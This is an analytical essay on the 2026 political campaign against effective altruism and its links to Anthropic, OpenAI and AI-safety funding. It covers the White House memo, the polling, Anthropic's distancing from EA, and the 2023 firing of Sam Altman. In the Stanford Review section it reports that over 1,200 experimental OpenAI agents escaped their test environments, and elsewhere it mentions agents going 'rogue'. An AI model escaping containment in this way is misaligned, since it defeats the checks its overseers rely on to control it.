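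David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advises Trump on AI, then blamed the same funding for Americans' distrust of AI. In November 2025, Fortune (2025) reported, he attributed the distrust to a $1 billion plot by a "Doomer Industrial Complex", a network of groups with money from EA billionaires. ("Doomer" is a mostly hostile name for someone who thinks AI may well cause human extinction.) Sacks cited Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher who has mapped hundreds of groups that favour strict AI rules and traced much of their money to a few donors. Even if her map is accurate, his conclusion could be wrong, because people had other reasons to distrust AI. Axios' *Trump bets party, presidency on AI* (2025) describes deep concern in poll after poll, particularly among people nervous about finding or keeping a job.

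Some of Trump's supporters were worried too. In May 2026 more than 60 of them, including his former strategist Steve Bannon, signed a letter from Humans First asking him to examine and approve the most powerful AI models before their release. According to the Washington Examiner's *From effective altruists to MAGA*, effective altruists had helped start the group, which made some Trump allies suspect it was a front for wealthy donors.

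Fortune (2026) reported in February that Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, was leading a separate contract dispute with Anthropic. He wanted the company to make Claude available for "all lawful purposes" under a deal worth roughly $200 million, while Anthropic wanted to keep its limits on military use. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth accused his opponents of using the "sanctimonious rhetoric" of effective altruism to force the military into submission. Nolan and Forlini quote this remark without a date, but it probably comes from the same dispute.

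### The September posts

*Trump's AI stance is politically toxic* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that by mid-September Dario Amodei had published an essay calling on AI companies to slow down, and Elon Musk and Sam Altman had publicly agreed with him. Trump rejected the idea. On 14 September he told Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, that "the robots will not be taking over" and that the whole thing was a hoax, Scribner reports. In a post that week he blamed a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centres, which he said pleased only China.

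Other people said the conspiracy was effective altruism. Also on 14 September, The Free Press published the essay in which Sankar called EA "the unseen force driving AI safety discourse". Sankar is chief technology officer of Palantir, which sells software to the US military. By the next day the Department of War, as the administration calls the Defense Department, had posted "Americanism, not effective altruism" on X. Michael told Fox News that calls for AI safety were rooted in an ideology he considered "pretty dystopian". On 16 September an account linked to the department posted a picture of Trump with his fist raised over the Pentagon. The caption said that the United States "will NEVER be an effective altruist country" (quoted in Mathur 2026, *P(doom)*).

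The news site Semafor treated the posts as a single effort. *Behind the Trump administration's pro-AI meme campaign* (Gold, 2026) reported that the administration was casting effective altruists as the enemy. The "Americanism" post appeared on @DoWCTO, an account named after the role Michael holds, the department's chief technology officer. The campaign's best-known slogan therefore apparently came from the office that had been fighting Anthropic since the winter.

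### The memo

A memo attacking effective altruism began circulating inside the White House the following week. Curi and Caputo (2026) obtained a copy and reported on it on 24 September in *Trump allies open new front against Anthropic CEO over AI "doomerism"*. A Trump political adviser who does not work for the White House wrote the memo with Trump in mind as a reader. It therefore shows what someone close to the president wanted him to believe, rather than government policy.

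The adviser wrote that the movement puts "foreigners over citizens, shrimp over families, future hypothetical people over the living", and possible machine minds over Americans. According to the memo, effective altruists built an "AI-doom pipeline", and Amodei was among the people who built their network. Under "The Anthropic knot", the memo lists his sister Daniela, who is Anthropic's president, and her husband, Holden Karnofsky, who used to run Open Philanthropy. Amodei had already denied being a member of the movement.

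Some of the hostility was personal and had little to do with philosophy. Curi and Caputo report that Trump's circle sees Anthropic as full of Biden-era liberals and "strange Californians". Months earlier, Anthropic staff had asked about a meeting between Amodei and Trump. Officials advised against it, and one explained that "Dario's a little too weird" for the president.

### The Stanford Review's investigation

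On 29 October the Stanford Review, a conservative student newspaper, accused effective altruists of a "premeditated effort" to win public support for a government slowdown of AI. Wang's article begins with the incident that OpenAI and Hugging Face disclosed on 21 July, in which more than 1,200 experimental OpenAI agents got out of their test environments. Two days later Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, introduced a bill requiring a kill switch for AI systems, and Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced a revised AI bill of his own. Anthropic is the second-largest contributor to Lieu's campaign and the largest to Obernolte's. On 28 July about 1,300 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter calling for a slowdown in automated AI development. Two non-profits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, helped organise the letter.

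Wang ties these non-profits to EA through their leaders' biographies and their money. Page Hedley of Guidelight has had an EA Forum account since 2015, spoke at an EA conference in 2016, and was a director at Longview Philanthropy from 2024 to 2025. Longview had received $17.9 million from Bankman-Fried's FTX Future Fund. Hedley's colleague Steven Adler donated to a political committee that gets most of its money from Anthropic through another group. Encode's supporters include Jaan Tallinn's Survival and Flourishing Fund.

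Hedley's links to the movement are fairly close, but some of the other links Wang cites are weak. FTX collapsed more than a year before Hedley's time at Longview, so the grant is very little evidence about Hedley. Wang also holds against Adler his work at the Roots of Progress Institute, whose founder Wang calls an effective altruist. The institute exists to promote technological progress, so having worked there is an unlikely sign of support for a slowdown.

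The article shows that some organisers of the letter came from EA circles, but these ties don't establish premeditation either. Proving that would take a plan or a message from before 21 July, and campaigners couldn't have arranged the escape of OpenAI's agents. People who had worried about AI for a decade were likely to respond quickly when something went wrong, and collecting 1,300 signatures requires organisers. Neither Guidelight nor Encode seems to have published a reply.

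Tracing ties in this way can make almost anyone look like part of a plot. For example, Peter Thiel co-founded both the Stanford Review and Palantir, and Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, wrote the essay that helped open the campaign against EA. These ties are not evidence that Sankar and the student journalists ever spoke.

Opponents of AI regulation have organisers too. In November an AI watchdog group published Model Republic's *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?*, which describes more than 80 influencers on X who probably took money to promote articles friendly to the AI industry. Some of the articles attacked "AI doomers". Most of the posts carried no disclosure, but one post with a disclosure mentioned Build American AI, a group connected to OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. The investigation doesn't show that anybody paid for the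 September attacks on EA.

### How the attack works

The memo draws on real facts about effective altruism. Most effective altruists are on the left, some fund shrimp welfare, and Bankman-Fried was the movement's most famous donor. The memo exaggerates by presenting a minor interest, or a belief in equality, as caring more about something else than about ordinary Americans.

| The memo's charge | What is true | Missing context |
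|---|---|---|
| Foreigners over citizens | Many EA donors give abroad, where they expect each dollar to do more | Counting a foreigner equally does not mean ranking her first |
| Shrimp over families | Some effective altruists fund shrimp welfare | Global health and catastrophic risks receive about 80 percent of EA-style giving, so shrimp can get only part of the rest |
| Future people over the living | Longtermists give great weight to future generations | About half the money goes to global health, and extinction would kill the living too |
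| Machine minds over Americans | Some effective altruists study whether AI systems could suffer | AI safety work is largely meant to keep people in control of AI |

The first charge reflects a real disagreement. Many Americans believe they owe more to their fellow citizens than to strangers abroad, and an effective altruist who counts everyone equally has to reject that. Instead of arguing this point, the adviser accused effective altruists of putting "foreigners over citizens", a position that hardly anyone holds and that is much easier to attack.

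The memo's treatment of Amodei relies more on suggestion. It puts him at the foundation of effective altruism, although Toby Ord and William MacAskill started the movement's first organisation and Amodei was an early donor with close family ties to it. The memo also brings up abortion, veganism and civil rights for digital minds, but Curi and Caputo note that it never directly connects these subjects to him. Readers can still make the connection, and Amodei has no specific claim to deny.

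These attacks move the argument away from AI. Amodei had written that every frontier company should act as if the Hugging Face incident had happened to it. An opponent could reply that the incident did little damage, that better security would prevent another, or that China would not slow down. Pointing out that effective altruists care about shrimp gives people a reason to stop listening to Amodei without answering his argument. It also requires no knowledge of the incident, so officials can reuse it against the next warning, however good the evidence for it.

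It can still be reasonable to ask who is giving a warning, because most people can't judge AI research and have to decide whom to trust. If all 1,300 signatories of the July letter had got their fears from the same few essays, their signatures would be much weaker evidence than 1,300 independent judgments. By September, though, the warnings no longer came only from people with EA connections. OpenAI had disclosed its own agents' escape, and Altman and Musk, who are rivals and not effective altruists, both supported a slower pace.

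Sacks gave the executives a better answer when he told Amodei and Altman to "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission" and to slow down on their own if their unreleased models frightened them. If they demanded their preferred regulations first, he would conclude that they wanted rules to protect their own companies. Vice President JD Vance likewise said that anyone building Frankenstein should stop. The companies can reply that competitors will overtake any firm that stops alone. This disagreement is about AI policy and doesn't depend on anything effective altruists believe.

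### Polls taken around the attacks

Nolan and Forlini observe that hostility to AI seemed to grow after the campaign began. They cite a Politico poll in which 63 percent of Americans saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity. Hashim and colleagues add that 17 percent of Trump voters thought this was almost certain, the same share as Kamala Harris's voters. But Politico published the poll on 16 September, a day or two after the "Americanism" post. Most respondents probably answered before they could have heard of the campaign, so the poll is better evidence of how worried people already were.

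Later polls also found widespread worry. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on 30 September, 73 percent of respondents were concerned about a threat to human survival and 86 percent supported independent safety standards for AI companies. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. The two pollsters asked different questions, so their figures can't be combined to show a trend.

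Even a clear rise in concern would not show that the attacks had failed, because they coincided with a few weeks of alarming AI news. The Week's *What really scares AI executives* (2026) describes leading researchers warning that AI could wipe out humanity before the end of the decade, executives calling for a slowdown, and reports of AI agents going "rogue". Suppose these events alone would have raised concern by 12 percentage points and the attacks reduced it by 4. Polls would then have shown a rise of 8 points, and commentators would have said the attacks had backfired, even though they had reduced concern. Likewise, if concern had fallen because the incidents stopped, the administration might have wrongly taken the credit.

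Averages can also hide a growing split between the parties. In YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, the share of liberals concerned about this rose from 42 percent in 2023 to 61 percent in 2026, while the share of conservatives went from 45 to 44 percent. Most of that period came before the attacks, but conservatives' concern could have stayed flat because events made them more worried while their party's leaders made them less so.

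*Trump and AI* (2026) surveyed 1,007 likely voters on 15 and 16 September, just as the campaign was starting. Republicans chose safety over innovation by 73 percent to 18. While 77 percent of them approved of Trump's performance as president, only 40 percent approved of his handling of AI policy, and 42 percent were not sure. Those who were not sure were probably the most open to persuasion by a campaign like this one. Repeating the survey, with an added question about whether people had heard the attacks, would give a much better idea of the campaign's effect.

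### Politicians, campaign money and policy

Republican politicians were divided over AI both before and after the campaign. By December 2025 Congress had twice rejected attempts to block state AI laws, according to Axios, and Senator Josh Hawley was already warning about the technology. In the week of the Pentagon's posts, Senator Susan Collins of Maine asked for a balance between AI's promise and its risks. Mike Rogers, the Republican candidate for the Senate in Michigan, said "we must slow down development of AI". A PAC with money from Trump was attacking a Colorado Democrat for supporting data centres. There is no clear public example of a Republican dropping an AI bill because its supporters had links to EA, although a legislator who did so might well not disclose the reason.

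Democrats could oppose Trump on AI without defending effective altruism. Barack Obama wrote that voluntary standards from a few companies would not be enough. Abdul El-Sayed, Rogers's Democratic opponent in Michigan, called in October for a ban on superintelligent AI, so both candidates there wanted to restrain the technology. The midterm elections were still a poor test of how well the attacks worked. Hashim and colleagues report that AI ranked only 22nd among voters' most important issues, roughly level with crime.

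The attacks also encouraged the movement's critics on the left to say that Trump was right to target it, but for the wrong reason. Futrelle (2026), in *What's the Matter With Effective Altruism?*, wrote in The Nation that EA's excesses were far worse than its doomerism. Three weeks later, Gyauch-Lewis (2026), in *The Sudden Return of Effective Altruism*, described EA as a justification for the antisocial oligarchy that Silicon Valley's elite wanted to build. A Democratic donor with money in an AI company told Curi and Caputo that effective altruists' beliefs were crazy and dangerous. The campaign may have damaged EA's reputation even among people who would never take Trump's advice about AI.

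The evidence from political donations is mixed. *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reports that Leading the Future, a large PAC that opposes AI regulation, raised nothing in the quarter ending 30 September. Brockman had withdrawn a $25 million donation after his staff objected. Meanwhile, pro-safety PACs were raising and spending millions. Transformer, which published the report, gets its main funding from Coefficient Giving, but the figures come from official filings. They mostly cover the months before the attacks, so they can't measure a reaction to them.

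Alex Bores's run for Congress shows that the first results of a political attack can be misleading. Bores, a New York legislator who wrote an AI safety bill, was the first target of the PAC Leading the Future. Semafor's *Trump’s AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury* reported that the attention helped his campaign. The PAC then spent $8.2 million against him, and he lost the primary. The winner, Micah Lasher, has since endorsed "aggressive federal regulation" of AI companies, so it isn't clear what the PAC gained.

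The administration's policy moved towards what AI safety groups had been asking for. In early October Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) lists Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent among its members. At its first meeting the group commissioned a report on the risks of AI in cybersecurity, biosecurity and the control of models. Hashim and Irwin report that it also told Emil Michael to set up a system for reporting AI incidents, about a month after he had traced the push for AI safety to a dystopian ideology. The attacks on effective altruism did not stop the administration from taking up incident reporting, one of the AI safety field's most familiar proposals. They may even have made that easier, because a system run by Michael was unlikely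 to be seen as an EA project.

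## Whether keeping a distance works

Anthropic had been playing down its links to effective altruism for more than a year when the White House memo named its chief executive as one of the people who built the movement. Two other organisations with roots in EA also changed how they presented themselves in 2025, Open Philanthropy by taking a new name and 80,000 Hours by narrowing its work to AI. Advocates of distancing expect it to protect an organisation from attack, while advocates of openness expect a denial to look worse once the connection comes out. Most of the evidence on both predictions comes from Anthropic's case.

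### Anthropic's ties to the movement

Dario Amodei's interest in EA-style giving is older than the name "effective altruism". Shultz, drawing on a New York Times investigation, dates it to 2008, when Amodei got involved with GiveWell. In a 2010 guest post for GiveWell's blog about where to give $10,000, he weighed a group that fought tuberculosis in adults against one that vaccinated African children. He leaned towards the first because he thought an adult's death was "perhaps 2 or 3 times worse" than an infant's, though he later changed his mind.

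Amodei seems to have had this habit before the effective altruism movement began. According to APPSO's *Claude创始人的魔幻半生* (2026), a Chinese summary of the same investigation, a college friend remembered him seriously discussing how many chickens' lives would equal one human life. He started college in 2001, about eight years before Giving What We Can was founded.

Amodei was the 43rd person to sign the Giving What We Can pledge. Amanda Askell, the philosopher who shapes the character of Anthropic's model Claude, was the 67th. Amodei also shared a house with his future brother-in-law, Holden Karnofsky, while Amodei was a technical adviser to Open Philanthropy. Anthropic's early investors included Dustin Moskovitz, Jaan Tallinn and Sam Bankman-Fried, three of the largest donors EA has had. Many of its early and senior employees called themselves effective altruists or had worked for EA organisations.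 The founders' promise to give away most of their wealth is another tie to EA.

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which can elect a majority of the company's board, had three members in the spring of 2025. Zachary Robinson ran the Centre for Effective Altruism, Neil Buddy Shah had been managing director of GiveWell, and Kanika Bahl ran Evidence Action, a charity that GiveWell has funded for years. Bahl had worked in global health since before EA existed, so her link to EA is weaker than theirs. The trust has since added people from outside the movement, including Ben Bernanke. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks the trust looks like a body for good corporate governance rather than AI safety, and notes that the founders and employees together can overrule it.

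Some of these ties are weak evidence of how the company runs today. Amazon and Google have also invested in Anthropic, and a pledge signed more than ten years ago doesn't show what the signer believes now. The staff and the original trustees are better evidence, because they were making or overseeing decisions at Anthropic when its leaders discussed EA with Wired.

### What its leaders said

In a 2023 podcast interview, Dario Amodei said he didn't consider himself an effective altruist but was "very sympathetic to a lot of it", and he has kept to roughly that position since. Daniela Amodei and Askell sounded less sympathetic in Steven Levy's March 2025 Wired article on Anthropic, and their comments started an argument that is still going on.

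| Statement | In its favour | Against it |
|---|---|---|
| Daniela Amodei: "I don't identify with that terminology" | People can decline a label, and can change their minds | Her 2017 wedding website said she and Karnofsky were "both excited about effective altruism" |
| Daniela Amodei: "a bit of an outdated term" | Many people had stopped using it after FTX collapsed | The head of the Centre for Effective Altruism was then one of Anthropic's trustees |
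| Daniela Amodei: "I'm not the expert" | Marrying an expert doesn't make someone an expert | She had known the movement well for years, and the remark suggests otherwise |
| Askell: "not a theme of the organization" | Anthropic sells AI models and has many employees with no interest in EA | Many early and senior staff came from EA, as did the trust's first members |
| Dario Amodei: not an effective altruist, but sympathetic | It acknowledges the influence | His early role was larger than "sympathetic" suggests |

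None of these statements is clearly false, but the Wired quotations leave a misleading impression. A reader who knew nothing else about Anthropic might think that few effective altruists work there.

Daniela Amodei gave a better answer in a later profile. She compared the relationship to overlapping with a political ideology "in some ways" without having a political affiliation. This lets her decline the label while acknowledging a connection that readers can ask about.

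### The dispute over candour

Soon after the Wired article, a writer on the EA Forum accused Anthropic of not being candid. The writer didn't mind the Amodeis declining the label, or think Anthropic should present itself as an EA organisation, but complained that they had made strong ties sound weak when they could have said that many people at Anthropic were motivated by EA principles. This worried the writer because the facts were so easy to check. If the company was evasive about something this small, the writer would trust it less when the stakes were higher.

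Several readers thought this was unfair. One pointed out that the dispute rested on two quotations totalling 44 words, in an article that had already described Anthropic's EA connections. In that context, the speakers may have been correcting the idea that Anthropic was an EA company. The same reader suggested that the speakers might use "effective altruism" to mean a particular social community, which they could have left while still caring about doing good. Another reader saw one slightly odd sentence and no evidence of a communications strategy.

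Commenters also disagreed about whether it was fair to use the wedding website against Daniela Amodei. Some thought this would be unfair in any walk of life, and one said that people had turned down leadership jobs in EA because they didn't want strangers on the Forum examining their private lives. Others replied that she helps run one of the most powerful companies in the world, and that a web page meant for hundreds of guests is hardly private. The second view seems right for this narrow purpose, since the page bears directly on what she told a journalist, but that would be a poor reason to examine the rest of her marriage.

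Perhaps the fairest description of Anthropic comes from an employee who identifies as an effective altruist. The employee wrote that the company is "vastly more EA-flavored than almost any other large company" but vastly less so than actual EA organisations. The employee found the quotations misleading in isolation and would not have said them, but added that it is very hard to look good when a journalist is searching for your most damaging remark.

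Another commenter distinguished a company that happens to be full of Mormons from one that calls itself a Mormon company. Anthropic has good reasons not to call itself an effective altruist company. Its customers and most of its investors did not agree to support a philosophy, and some of its harshest critics are effective altruists who want it to stop building more powerful AI. But executives at a company that happens to be full of Mormons could still say, when asked, that many of their colleagues are Mormon.

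### Gooen's comparison with FTX

Ozzie Gooen, a forecasting researcher in the EA community, thought some of the criticism was fair but defended Anthropic's general approach. He compared it with Bankman-Fried's, who talked about EA constantly and made it central to his self-promotion. Gooen said several effective altruists had been privately upset about this at the time because it tied the movement's reputation to a company it didn't control. EA suffered severely when FTX collapsed.

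Gooen thought Anthropic was keeping as much distance from EA as it "semi-honestly" could. He thought this was probably good for both, since Anthropic avoids a damaged brand and EA isn't tied to an AI developer that could easily have a scandal of its own. But he didn't want anyone at the company to lie, and he had mixed feelings about the Wired quotations.

One commenter accepted Anthropic's distance from EA but objected to how the company had gone about it, because a speaker who implies that she hardly knows EA looks shifty and makes EA look toxic. The commenter suggested saying that there had been some overlap, that EA was mostly a nice philosophy, and that it did not guide the company. Gooen agreed, and both seem to have wanted the sort of answer that Daniela Amodei later gave.

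Gooen's comparison shows that openness about ties to EA and evasiveness about them harm different people. Bankman-Fried's openness helped FTX while the movement was popular, but EA took most of the reputational damage afterwards. An evasive answer mostly damages trust in the person who gives it, though effective altruists may also feel disowned.

His argument that distance protects EA has held up less well, because it works only if outsiders accept that the two are separate. The day after Anthropic's shares began trading, a column about the company's new billionaires ran under the headline *Effective Altruism's big payday* (Stock, 2026). Two weeks later Fortune published a column addressed to effective altruists, *How Silicon Valley uses 'effective altruism' for moral laundering* (Scharpf, 2026), filed it under Anthropic and illustrated it with a picture of Bankman-Fried. Anthropic therefore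 appeared alongside Bankman-Fried, who had advertised his connection to EA, even though the company had played down its own.

### The share prospectus

Anthropic filed its prospectus on 26 October 2026, a month after the memo. In the opening pages, it explains its public purpose, trust and share classes without mentioning effective altruism. It describes the trustees as people with expertise in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. EA isn't among the ten main takeaways from Mowshowitz's close reading of the filing either. If the name appears deeper in the document, Anthropic gave it little prominence.

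Some of the language would still sound familiar to an effective altruist. Anthropic's stated purpose refers to "the long-term benefit of humanity", and *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (Ortutay, 2026) quotes its hope of bringing humanity "safely into an era" in which AI has enormous influence. That isn't strong evidence of EA thinking, since plenty of technology companies say they want to benefit humanity. Mowshowitz concluded that Anthropic wanted to claim a big mission while sounding as much as possible like a normal company.

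*Anthropic IPO filing warns of 'political backlash' over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the company warned investors its position on safety could bring "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action". A headline on *Dario Amodei*, Fortune's page of coverage about him, lists the feud with the Pentagon and Amodei's own reputation among the other risks. The political warning was in effect about attacks on the company's views on AI, but its opponents were also attacking it for EA. An investor who had read only that warning would not have expected criticism of EA causes such as shrimp welfare.

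### A funder changes its name

Open Philanthropy became Coefficient Giving in November 2025. It had developed as the adviser to one couple, Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, and said it now wanted to work with many more donors. In the new name, "co" stands for collaboration and "efficient" for getting more out of each dollar. In mathematics, a coefficient multiplies the quantity next to it.

The funder did not list escaping EA's reputation among its reasons for changing its name. That could have been an unstated reason, but the change was badly suited to it, because the old name never mentioned effective altruism and the new one refers to efficiency, one of the things EA's critics dislike most. The funder also kept its main donors, its method of comparing causes and its practice of publishing grants. It has looked for outside donors to AI safety work, in line with its stated purpose for the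 new name. David Sacks attacked EA billionaires' funding of AI safety in the same month as the name change, but his attack can't have been the cause, because a new name takes many months to plan.

Critics, including the Bull Moose Project, easily connected the funding to the new name. After Jacob Coxon's resignation in September 2026, an independent researcher named Kevin Bass traced funding links between AI safety organisations and Moskovitz, who holds Anthropic shares. By early November, Bass's posts had reached Chinese readers through a TMTPost interview, *AI安全背后的哲学思想，有效利他主义如何影响硅谷？*. The interviewer used the new name. The technology writer being interviewed thought the accusations amounted to a conspiracy theory, since the funders' real agenda was the one they stated openly, to keep AI from getting out of control.

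The new name has probably confused some readers, who may not realise that "Open Philanthropy" in an old article and "Coefficient Giving" in a new one are the same organisation. An opponent could present the name change as concealment. But so far critics have focused on where the money comes from and where it goes, which would have been the same under either name.

### 80,000 Hours turns to AI

80,000 Hours announced in 2025 that it would put most of its new effort into helping people make the transition to AGI go well. It thought AGI could plausibly arrive by 2030 and that few people were working on the risks. It kept its older advice on other causes online.

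The charity changed its focus without renouncing EA. It still wanted to help people do as much good as possible with their careers, but said that most of the best ways to do so now involved AI. An effective altruist could disagree with that conclusion and still recognise the reasoning. Later that year, Arden Koehler's memo defended building EA.

The main harm was to other parts of the movement. 80,000 Hours had introduced many people to EA, and a student who wants to work on malaria or factory farming is now less likely to find EA that way. But the charity has become easier for outsiders to understand and harder to accuse of bait-and-switch, because visitors can see immediately that it wants them to work on AI.

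This example is weak evidence about whether distancing protects anyone, because 80,000 Hours still has its history, founders and vocabulary, and anyone looking for its connection to EA could easily find it. The example does show that an organisation can specialise in AI safety without having to explain away its origins.

### Whether distance prevented attacks

Keeping its distance from EA did not stop Anthropic's political opponents from calling it an EA project. On 15 September 2026, the day after The Free Press published Sankar's essay, the New York Post attacked Amodei's proposal to give outside evaluators from METR permanent access to AI companies. Barrabi (2026), in *Meet Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s handpicked super-woke globalists*, traced METR's roots to leading effective altruists and noted that Bankman-Fried had been an early investor in Anthropic. The memo followed nine days later.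 Journalists with no part in the dispute also ignored the denials. The Brazilian profile *Quem é Dario Amodei, o CEO da Anthropic*, in Estadão, introduces him as a follower of rationalism and effective altruism.

However, Anthropic would probably have been a target even without any EA ties, because of its feud with the Pentagon and Amodei's call for a slowdown. Sources told Curi and Caputo that Trump's surrogates found Amodei an easy foil because of his politics and his focus on AI safety. One person close to the administration called him "the embodiment of an ideology and globalist approach to innovation". EA was a convenient way to discredit him if the administration was already looking for one.

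Comparing Anthropic with its rivals doesn't settle whether keeping a distance from EA works. Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk also supported a slower pace in September, and none of them became the face of effective altruism. But their companies have weaker ties to EA than Anthropic does, and they were on better terms with the administration, either of which might explain the difference. A company with Anthropic's history and no quarrel with the Pentagon would be a much better test, but there isn't one.

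Successful distancing would also be hard to see. Suppose 40 AI organisations have similar EA ties and half keep quiet about them. Critics attack 10 of the 20 open organisations and 4 of the 20 quiet ones, so keeping quiet has reduced the chance of being attacked from 50 percent to 20 percent. But people reading the news would see four organisations that tried and failed to hide their ties, and would not hear about the 16 quiet ones that avoided attack.

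Keeping a distance from EA is unlikely to protect Anthropic from scrutiny. Distance should work best for a small organisation that nobody has a reason to investigate. Anthropic is worth more than $1 trillion and its chief executive publishes essays about the future of humanity, so reporters will read its founders' old blog posts whatever the company says about them. Its statements could still have helped with customers or job applicants who would have been put off by an EA company. The successful share sale in November is consistent with that, but investors had many other reasons to buy.

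### Whether denial made the exposure worse

Daniela Amodei's answer to Wired has been quoted both in Anthropic's defense and against it. Curi and Caputo quoted it in September 2026 when giving Anthropic's side, so it at least provided a ready reply to the memo. Two months later Shultz quoted it as evidence that the Amodeis were "full of it", and responded "C'moooon". He thought they were smart to distance themselves from EA after Bankman-Fried, but mocked them for how they did it.

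Evasive answers also make it easier to present public facts as secrets. After the Wall Street Journal profiled Askell in February 2026, *The cult that wants to give human rights to robots* (Orlowski, 2026) claimed that the fallout had revealed an EA influence "previously kept well hidden". But Wired had described the connections eleven months earlier, and EA Forum users had then argued about them at length. The claim is still easier to believe about a company whose president has called effective altruism an outdated term.

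The memo is a counterexample, because it would have needed no changes if Amodei had spent the previous three years calling himself an effective altruist. The adviser who wrote it might even have found such statements useful to quote. The evidence that denial backfires comes mostly from people who value candour for its own sake, such as Forum members and writers who were already sceptical of Anthropic. Denial did real damage among them, and some said they now doubted the leadership's integrity on larger questions.

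One commenter in the 2025 argument advised Anthropic to be open about EA because nobody cared about it except effective altruists and a few critics acting in bad faith. The commenter soon admitted to overstating this, and by the autumn of 2026 the claim was badly out of date. The advice may still have been good. Dario Amodei said in 2023 that he was not an effective altruist but was very sympathetic to much of it. The memo still included him, but his answer gave Shultz much less to work with than his sister Daniela's did, because he had already admitted his sympathy.

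## How the label works among AI researchers and companies

People who build AI systems are far more likely than the general public to know what effective altruism is. Many have worked with effective altruists, and many remember when directors with EA ties helped fire the head of OpenAI in November 2023. Nobody seems to have surveyed AI engineers about EA as carefully as Rethink Priorities surveyed the public, so the best evidence comes from the OpenAI firing and from interviews with people who joined the AI safety field or decided not to.

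### The firing of Sam Altman

OpenAI was then a non-profit that controlled a company, and its board's job was to make sure its AI benefited humanity. The six directors were Sam Altman, the chief executive; Greg Brockman, the president; Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist; and three outsiders, Helen Toner, Tasha McCauley and Adam D'Angelo. On 17 November, Sutskever and the outsiders removed Altman. Nearly all of OpenAI's employees threatened to quit, and he was back within five days.

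Semafor's *The AI industry turns against its favorite philosophy* (2023) described all three outsiders as having "deep ties" to EA, but some had much deeper ties than others.

| Director | Ties to EA | Part in the dismissal |
|---|---|---|
| Helen Toner | Worked at Open Philanthropy, then at a Georgetown think tank it funded | Later gave a detailed public account of the reasons |
| Tasha McCauley | On the board of Effective Ventures, a central EA organisation | Later testified about the reasons |
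| Adam D'Angelo | Had worked with the EA donor Dustin Moskovitz at Facebook and sat on the board of his software company | Probably asked for written evidence against Altman; kept his seat afterwards |
| Ilya Sutskever | None known, though Semafor thought his views on AI were sympathetic | Wrote the memo that set out the evidence |

A majority of six is four, so Toner and McCauley could not have removed Altman without the other two.

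OpenAI saw the label as a problem even before the board fired Sam Altman. It had told a journalist that "none of our board members are effective altruists", a claim that was hard to defend given Toner's and McCauley's backgrounds. According to The Wall Street Journal, executives worried that the press would portray them as "a bunch of effective altruists", and they were discussing this two days before the firing on a Slack channel that included Sutskever.

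### How EA got the blame

OpenAI's board announced that Sam Altman had not been "consistently candid" with it but gave no examples. People had to guess at a motive, and EA was an easy one to suggest because a jury had convicted Sam Bankman-Fried two weeks earlier. Fortune (2023) pointed out that the companies of "the two Sams" both had links to the movement. The Daily Beast said that none of it made sense without the directors' ideology. Vinod Khosla, OpenAI's first venture investor, blamed their "religion of 'effective altruism'" in *OpenAI’s Board Set Back the Promise of Artificial Intelligence*. A week earlier, he had told a conference that people worry too much about a company's structure.

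Altman's side may have encouraged this explanation. *Sam Altman and the Question of Trust at OpenAI*, an anonymous second-hand account, reports that his crisis adviser, Chris Lehane, called Altman's firing a coup by rogue effective altruists and wanted Altman's allies to fight back hard on social media. McCauley later testified she had heard that Altman and Brockman were phoning employees to tell them about an "evil coup", according to The Mendocino Voice (2026).

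Toner gave a different explanation in May 2024. Fortune (2024) reported her saying that for years Altman had withheld information from the board, misrepresented what was happening at the company and sometimes lied outright. She said the directors had learned about the launch of ChatGPT from Twitter, for example. She denied that a technical advance had frightened them. Marcus argues in *Disturbing and misleading efforts to defame Helen Toner through misdirection* that her complaint was about trust, and that two members of the new board replied by rebutting a claim about safety that she hadn't made. If he is right, neither side thinks Altman was fired out of fear of a dangerous new model.

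### What the witnesses said later

Testimony in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI supports much of Toner's account. In the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, from October 2025, Sutskever says he sent the outside directors a 52-page memo that began by accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying". He thought they should fire Altman and had been considering it for at least a year, but he waited until most of the board was "not obviously friendly with Sam".

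Most of Sutskever's screenshots came from Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer. She testified that Altman would tell one person one thing and another person the opposite, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (2026). Neither Sutskever nor Murati has any known background in EA, so it is hard to attribute the whole affair to the movement.

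Sutskever also testified that the board's process was rushed, and he blamed the directors' inexperience. He had believed what Murati told him about other people without checking it with them, and said he had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge". In May 2026 an advisory jury sided with OpenAI and the judge dismissed Musk's claims, as KTVU's *Live updates* reported. But Musk's case was about whether OpenAI had abandoned its charitable mission, so the verdict didn't settle whether Altman deserved to lose his job.

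EA ideas may still have influenced how much the directors minded being misled. One episode in the memo concerned whether a new model, GPT-4 Turbo, required an internal safety review. Someone who believes AI could kill everyone will probably take a false answer to that question more seriously than someone who sees OpenAI as an ordinary software company.

Sutskever also recalled a meeting after the firing at which executives warned that OpenAI would be destroyed if Altman did not return. Toner replied, in effect, that its destruction could be consistent with the mission. That is a defensible reading of a non-profit's duties, since the mission was to benefit humanity and the company was only a means to it. But to an engineer with a lot of OpenAI shares, it would have sounded as if a director with EA ties was willing to lose the company.

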